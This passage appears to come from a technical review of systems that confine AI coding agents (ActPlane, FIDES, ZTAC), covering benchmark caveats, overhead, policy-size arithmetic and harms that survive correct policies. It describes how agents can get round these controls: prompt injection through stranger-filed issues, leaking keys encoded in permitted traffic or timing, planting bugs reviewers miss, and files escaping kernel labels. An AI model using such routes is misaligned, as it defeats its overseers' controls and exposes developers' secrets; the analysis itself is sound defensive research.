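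The overall score makes weak systems look better than they are. A system that did nothing would score 40%, only a few points below the first three, because it would leave all 76 obedient sequences alone.

A language model did the scoring and was given the correct answer, any warning and the agent's next steps. Zheng and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen judgements, along with those the model had flagged as doubtful, and agreed with all of them. They repeated the benchmark with a different model as agent and judge, and ActPlane again came first, with 77.4%.

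Under the judge's instructions, a violation counts as resolved if the agent sees a warning and may try to comply, even if the forbidden action has already happened. That is a sensible test for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but a compromised agent would ignore the warning, so the result is weaker evidence about security.

The version without explanations gives a better idea of that case. It detected 75.4% of violations, almost the same as the full system's 77.2%, but the agent complied after only 31.4% of those detections, compared with 97.7% when it got an explanation. Most of ActPlane's advantage over its own kernel labels therefore depends on a cooperative agent. Its advantage over the tool-level systems is more relevant to security, since they detected only 34–40% of violations. However, some ActPlane rules only notify, so detecting a violation doesn't always prevent it.

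FIDES's low score is little evidence of how well it works as a defence. It was designed to stop untrusted text from steering an agent, whereas the 38 rules come from projects' own instructions for developing software. Another model also translated the rules for each system, so a poor translation would lower a system's score even if its mechanism were sound. When Zheng and colleagues showed the translator the 28 violations that ActPlane had missed and let it revise the rules once, ActPlane caught 26 of them. They tested the revised rules on the same violations that had prompted the changes, so new violations might still get past them.

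On 21 complete programming tasks from the OctoBench benchmark, ActPlane raised the score for doing what the user asked by 9.9 points and the score for following rules by 2.8 points. The researchers chose these 21 from 217 tasks because they contained rules that ActPlane can enforce.

### Overhead and the 361 safety tasks

ActPlane's overhead ranged from 1.9% for a recorded agent session to 8.4% for a large software build with 100 rules loaded. Opening a file took 0.6 microseconds without ActPlane, 6.9 with 32 rules and 13.4 with 100. No rule fired in any of these runs, so the measurements exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

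In the 361-task safety test, ActPlane prevented 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes. The benchmark's own evaluator scored each task by examining the state of the workspace afterward, not by whether the agent noticed a warning, so the result is better evidence about harm than the benchmark of project rules. However, the score doesn't measure completed work. ActPlane also intervened in about 41 of the 255 tasks that were safe without it, and the score doesn't show how many of those the agent could still finish.

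The test was also easier in one respect than defending against a prompt injection. These tasks ask for the unsafe step, so a model that reads the task description can often identify the danger and write a ban. It found something to ban in 303 of the 361 tasks. In a prompt injection, an issue filed by a stranger could lead the coding agent to do the same harm even though the developer's request contained no sign of it.

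### How many rules somebody has to write

Administrative effort also separates the models. Suppose an organisation has T tools and O protected objects, such as files or databases, and keeps a separate list for each tool. It then needs up to

T × O

rules. With labels, it gives each tool and each object one label and writes a small table that says which kinds of tool may use which kinds of object. With a kinds of tool and b kinds of object, the total is

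T + O + (a × b).

Labels need fewer entries when (T − 1)(O − 1) is greater than (a × b) + 1. Some examples:

| Case | Tools | Objects | Kinds of tool × kinds of object | Separate lists | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer with two secrets files | 3 | 2 | 2 × 2 | 6 | 9 |
| A team | 12 | 40 | 3 × 4 | 480 | 64 |
| The same team, with every tool and object a special case | 12 | 40 | 12 × 40 | 480 | 532 |

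When the team in the second row adds a tool, it needs 40 more rules if it uses separate lists, but only one more label if it uses labels. Each missing rule may leave a route open. However, a wrong label affects every rule that uses it, while a wrong list entry affects only one tool and one object.

The number of tools can understate how many rules a policy needs. Roy's deny list reached 586 rules for two paths because every command the shell can run behaved like another tool. Label tables can also grow large, as with Fedora's 73,000 SELinux rules.

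A single checkpoint keeps path rules from multiplying with each new tool, without using labels. ZTAC's 26 default path patterns apply both to direct requests and to programs the agent starts, so a new tool needs no new path rules. If an organisation only wants to control which files its agents open, a checkpoint like this takes less work than labels. Labels are worth the extra work when the policy has to follow data after somebody has read it.

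Labels still require work after they are in place. Tools have to label the data they return, so Costa and colleagues wrote wrapper functions around AgentDojo's tools for their tests. When labels spread too far, people also have to release harmless data. A team that saves 416 entries at the start would lose that saving after 21 days if people had to release 20 mislabelled files a day and each decision took as long as writing a rule.

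*AgentLoupe* (2026), which uses kernel labels to record what agents do, limits this spread by starting a new chain of labels with each independent prompt. This works for tracing events, but a system that enforces secrecy can't safely do the same, because a secret from the last task may still be in the agent's memory or files.

### Harms that remain under a correct policy

Some harms remain even if every rule is right and every component works. The first is that an agent can leak data by encoding it in permitted traffic, as with the two disguised keys that got past ZTAC. According to Commey, searching for patterns can't stop either attack. Labels can be used to block a key without recognising it, but an agent can still leak the key wherever the policy lets labelled data out, for instance to the model's provider. FIDES's guarantee also doesn't cover timing or the length of network messages,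 both of which can carry data.

The more reliable remedy is to give secrets and outgoing connections to separate agents. ZTAC supports this only in part. An operator can give each agent different tools, but all agents on one broker share its list of websites, so separation requires a separate broker for each group of agents. Even then, any answer that passes from the agent with the secret to the agent with the connection can carry a little information, as the test results do in the scenario.

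An agent can also do harm through actions the policy rightly allows, such as adding a bug to the source code it has to edit. A reviewer may see the exact change and still miss the bug. Some of the unsafe outcomes ActPlane failed to prevent, such as harmful messages, were of this kind.

Costa and colleagues report zero successful attacks with FIDES's policy checks on, meaning that no attack broke the policy. Attackers could still have influenced what the agent wrote. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks, which Costa and colleagues removed after examining them by hand. Across the systems they tested, they removed cases where a policy had blocked the action, where a policy allowed it, and where the attack only altered text.

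The remaining harm comes from files that an unconfined program runs later. ZTAC blocked three of the eight attacks of this kind and held the other five. But its rules can't cover the project's own tests and build instructions, which have the developer's full authority if the developer runs them outside the sandbox.

A company could require that everything in the project run under the same limits, whoever starts it. The developer would then share the agent's restrictions and, under a system like ZTAC, would be unable to run builds that start other programs. Kernel labels could instead mark each file the agent wrote and restrict any program that runs it. But the systems of Cui and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues keep their labels in one machine's kernel, so a coworker or build server that downloads the project gets the files without the labels.
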